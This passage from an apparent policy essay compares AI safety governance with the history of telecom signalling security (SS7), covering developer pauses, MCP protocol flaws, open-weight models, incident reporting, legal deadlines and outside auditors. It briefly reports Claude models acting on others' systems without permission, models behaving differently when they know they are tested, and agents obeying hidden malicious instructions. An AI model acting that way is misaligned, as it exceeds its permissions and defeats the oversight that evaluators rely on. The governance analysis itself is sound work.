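TCAPsec offered little to its first adopters. AI safeguards are more like signalling filters, because a developer that filters its models' answers or isolates its tests is safer immediately, whatever its rivals do. However, a developer that delays a model may lose customers to a rival that releases one, whereas phone operators did not lose customers to competitors by paying for firewalls.

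Anthropic acted on this worry in February 2026, when it dropped a promise to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready in time. The promise had been part of its 2023 policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Co-founder Jared Kaplan said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Firstpost reported. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), calls the difficulty a "collective action problem". If one developer stopped while others continued, those "with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. The document concedes that this has not happened yet.

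European operators could have given much the same reason for ignoring TCAPsec, and theirs would have been easier to verify, because anyone can calculate how little an operator gains from being the only one to encrypt. Anthropic's argument depends on a forecast of what its rivals would do and how much ground it would lose by pausing, and a company under commercial pressure has a motive to make that forecast pessimistic.

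Developers slowed down several times in 2026. By 1 September, both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some of their work (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Some people in the industry credited a joint letter, endorsed by both companies, that asked for government help to build a way of slowing frontier development if necessary (Fortune, 2026). On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. He attributed the delay to higher standards, not to any specific incident (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

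These decisions count against the idea that no developer can wait, but they are weak evidence of what a company would do if safety required waiting a year.

Having fewer companies should also make agreement easier. A thousand phone operators form 499,500 pairs, while five AI developers form ten. Anthropic's policy already includes promises that take effect when the company is confident that its main competitors are doing the same. Such conditional promises are a reasonable answer to the problem, but they work only if companies can verify one another's conduct, and they give a single holdout a lot of influence. Meta has not signed the EU's code for general-purpose models, and some developers are in countries whose governments have joined none of the voluntary agreements.

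### Old versions, and models nobody can recall

Fixing SS7 would have required every connected network to change its equipment. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it for everyone in a day. Its customers may have built software around the old version and want some notice, but the developer does not need its competitors' consent.

Protocols are harder to change, and MCP has already begun to accumulate outdated features. Bucknall and colleagues describe how its first login rules let an unfamiliar application register itself with a server automatically. Many server developers lacked the expertise to implement this safely. One study found a flaw in this method in 96.6% of the servers it tested that used authorization. In November 2025 MCP's maintainers adopted a better method but kept the old one as a fallback for software that still needed it.

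In April 2026, OX Security, a software security company, disclosed that MCP's official software kits would start a program on the user's computer without checking the instruction to do so. One proposed fix, starting only verified servers, would have stopped every existing server of this type from launching until its author updated it. Anthropic replied that this was not a vulnerability in MCP, because the protocol treats an application's settings as trustworthy and expects the application's developer to protect them. That division of responsibility may be fair on a well-managed computer, but SS7 also relied on the good conduct of whoever was already inside the network, and that assumption became harder to abandon with every operator that joined.

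The differences between phones and AI are least reassuring for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Meta, Mistral and several Chinese companies have released such models. The developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone switch to it, and users can strip out the safeguards. A downloaded model may even be harder to retire than SS7. Phone operators need other networks to answer their messages, so the networks could in theory all refuse the old protocol on the same day, but anyone with a copy of a model can keep running it without others' cooperation. Any test or safeguard meant to protect outsiders therefore has to come before the release.

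### Weaknesses with no known fix

In 2001, 3GPP knew what was wrong with SS7 and had written a remedy, but operators had yet to adopt it. Some of AI's weaknesses have reached the same stage. Developers know how to require a login on a public MCP server and how to disconnect a cyberattack test from the internet.

Other weaknesses have no fix to adopt yet. Nobody can guarantee that a model will behave the same way after its release as it did when it knew it was being tested. Bucknall and colleagues note that researchers have no robust way to stop agents from following malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. They add that frequent updates to the underlying models can change an agent's weaknesses within months, for better or worse. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards the model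 will then need.

The phone networks are good evidence of what happens when an industry may choose whether to apply a remedy it already has. They are much weaker evidence of how to regulate a danger that specialists still do not understand, and this is the most important limit on the comparison with AI. For such dangers, a standard can require companies to measure the problem, disclose what they find and pay for research, but it cannot require a cure.

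### Published adoption figures

If regulators had repeated ENISA's 2017 survey every year, they would have known much sooner whether voluntary guidance was working. AI developers could publish comparable figures, such as the share of their agents' internal activity that a monitor reviews, or the dates when any safeguard was switched off. The foundation that looks after MCP could regularly count servers that don't require a login, instead of leaving this to companies that sell security products.

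Collecting the figures would take staff time, and the most detailed ones might help attackers. Choosing what to count is harder. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) observes that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about the goals of a drug trial or the airworthiness of a plane. A poor measure could also reward the appearance of safety, as a count of signalling filters would if most of them let attacks through.

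Those are reasons to begin with simple facts that leave little room for interpretation, such as whether a filter was running, and not to expect much from publication alone. Public emissions data did not make the members of Responsible Care clean up faster than other companies.

### Compulsory incident reports

European rules on telecoms incidents mostly left out signalling abuse, and the provision on deceptive models in California's SB 53 would probably not have covered the break-ins by Claude models. A rule could cover any case where a model acts on someone else's systems without permission, even if it hides nothing.

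Aviation is the usual model for incident reporting. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* attributes aviation's safety partly to compulsory reporting and to the sharing of reports among companies and authorities. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, researchers who study nuclear power and aviation also want AI companies to report near misses. Such reports matter because a near miss is often the only warning of a rare disaster.

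The main burden is the search, which for Anthropic covered hundreds of millions of transcripts. A company that never searches has nothing to report and may appear safer than one that does, as may a phone operator that doesn't monitor its signalling. Rules that require companies to report should therefore also require them to search.

Companies will object that their reports would help attackers and give lawyers material for lawsuits. Both fears are reasonable, and they could lead companies to interpret the duty as narrowly as possible. A regulator could accept a full confidential report within days and publish a shorter account later. But the law would have to set the publication date, because CISA, when it was free to decide, left its experts' study of phone networks unpublished for more than four years.

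### A deadline after which a voluntary code becomes law

The GSMA published its leasing code in 2023 but set no date for judging whether it had worked. Ofcom stepped in two years later, using powers it happened to have. Legislators could prepare for the possibility that a voluntary AI code fails by passing a law that would apply to frontier developers from a set date unless an independent count showed that all of them were already following the code.

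A deadline would also let a government act before a disaster. Many industries got strict outside checks only after one, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). US companies did not need approval to sell a new medicine until after one killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation was a partial exception, because its leaders supported federal certification in 1926, believing the business could not grow without it. Amodei has similarly asked for "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or by organisations they license.

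A serious objection is that an early law could preserve immature methods. If a government had made MAPsec compulsory in 2001, for example, operators would have had to install a system that 3GPP replaced six years later. AI methods go out of date even faster, and a law that named particular tests could force companies to keep running them after models had learned to recognise them.

Legislators can reduce this danger by requiring a result and leaving the method open. A law passed in 2001, for example, could have set a date by which operators had to be able to verify who sent them a message. Britain's telecoms code lets an operator depart from the recommended measures if it can explain why. For AI, the law could require developers to test for a danger, publish the results and give access to outside reviewers, while a regulator revised the technical guidance every year. Such duties are vaguer,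 so they are harder to enforce and give companies more to dispute.

Deadlines also slip, as the EU's did for high-risk AI. A deadline would be more credible if it did not depend on work that the companies could delay.

### End dates for insecure versions

Browser makers made website certificates safer by refusing those that lasted too long. The phone industry never set a date for refusing unprotected SS7 messages. MCP's maintainers could still set one for their old login method. MCP's official software could warn users for a year, then stop connecting to servers that still use only that method. Bucknall and colleagues suggest such warnings, along with free tools for scanning and certifying servers. HTTPS spread after browsers began warning users about insecure sites and Let's Encrypt offered free certificates.

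Some tools would stop working, and small companies would bear most of the burden. Developers might also switch to unofficial software that ignored the date, though free tools would make this less likely. The change would be less disruptive now than after more businesses come to depend on the protocol.

Eight companies, including Amazon's cloud division, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, hold nearly all the seats on the board of MCP's foundation. Two lead maintainers, appointed for life, have the final say over the protocol. Such a small group could set an end date quickly, which operators never managed to do for SS7. It could also refuse a security measure that was inconvenient for its members. Bucknall and colleagues do not accuse anyone of abusing this power, but they point out that the wider community cannot remove the people who hold it.

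End dates make less sense for the models themselves. A new certificate rule is normally stricter than the one it replaces, but a newer model is more capable and, as the UK AI Security Institute found, may be harder to monitor. A law that automatically retired old models could therefore increase risk, and would prevent researchers from studying them.

### Outside auditors with access

Ofcom could compel operators to answer its questions about leasing, but Enea's data cast doubt on some of the replies. An auditor therefore needs to be able to examine systems as well as ask questions. The poor results of certification in the chemical industry are another reason for auditors to test safeguards themselves.

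Giving auditors access is more practical for AI than it would have been for phone networks, because a few well-staffed teams could cover the frontier developers. Auditing more than a thousand phone operators on every continent would take a very large number of specialists. Amodei has proposed that evaluators work inside AI companies with "employee-like access", on terms like those METR has agreed with Anthropic.

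Companies will point to the danger of leaks. An outsider with an employee's access could steal trade secrets or the model itself, or be hacked by someone trying to steal them. Good security and a few vetted auditors would limit that risk, though not remove it. Reviews are harder to keep independent while the developer can redact the findings, as Anthropic could with METR's. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation into a wider fight over how much of such reviews the public gets to see. A regulator could choose the auditors and decide on redactions, and the developers could share the cost through a fee.

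Even a fully independent auditor would have to use today's methods, and METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in risk. A certificate marked only "passed" would hide that doubt. Auditors should be free to report that they cannot reach a conclusion, and the law would need to specify what a developer must do in that case.
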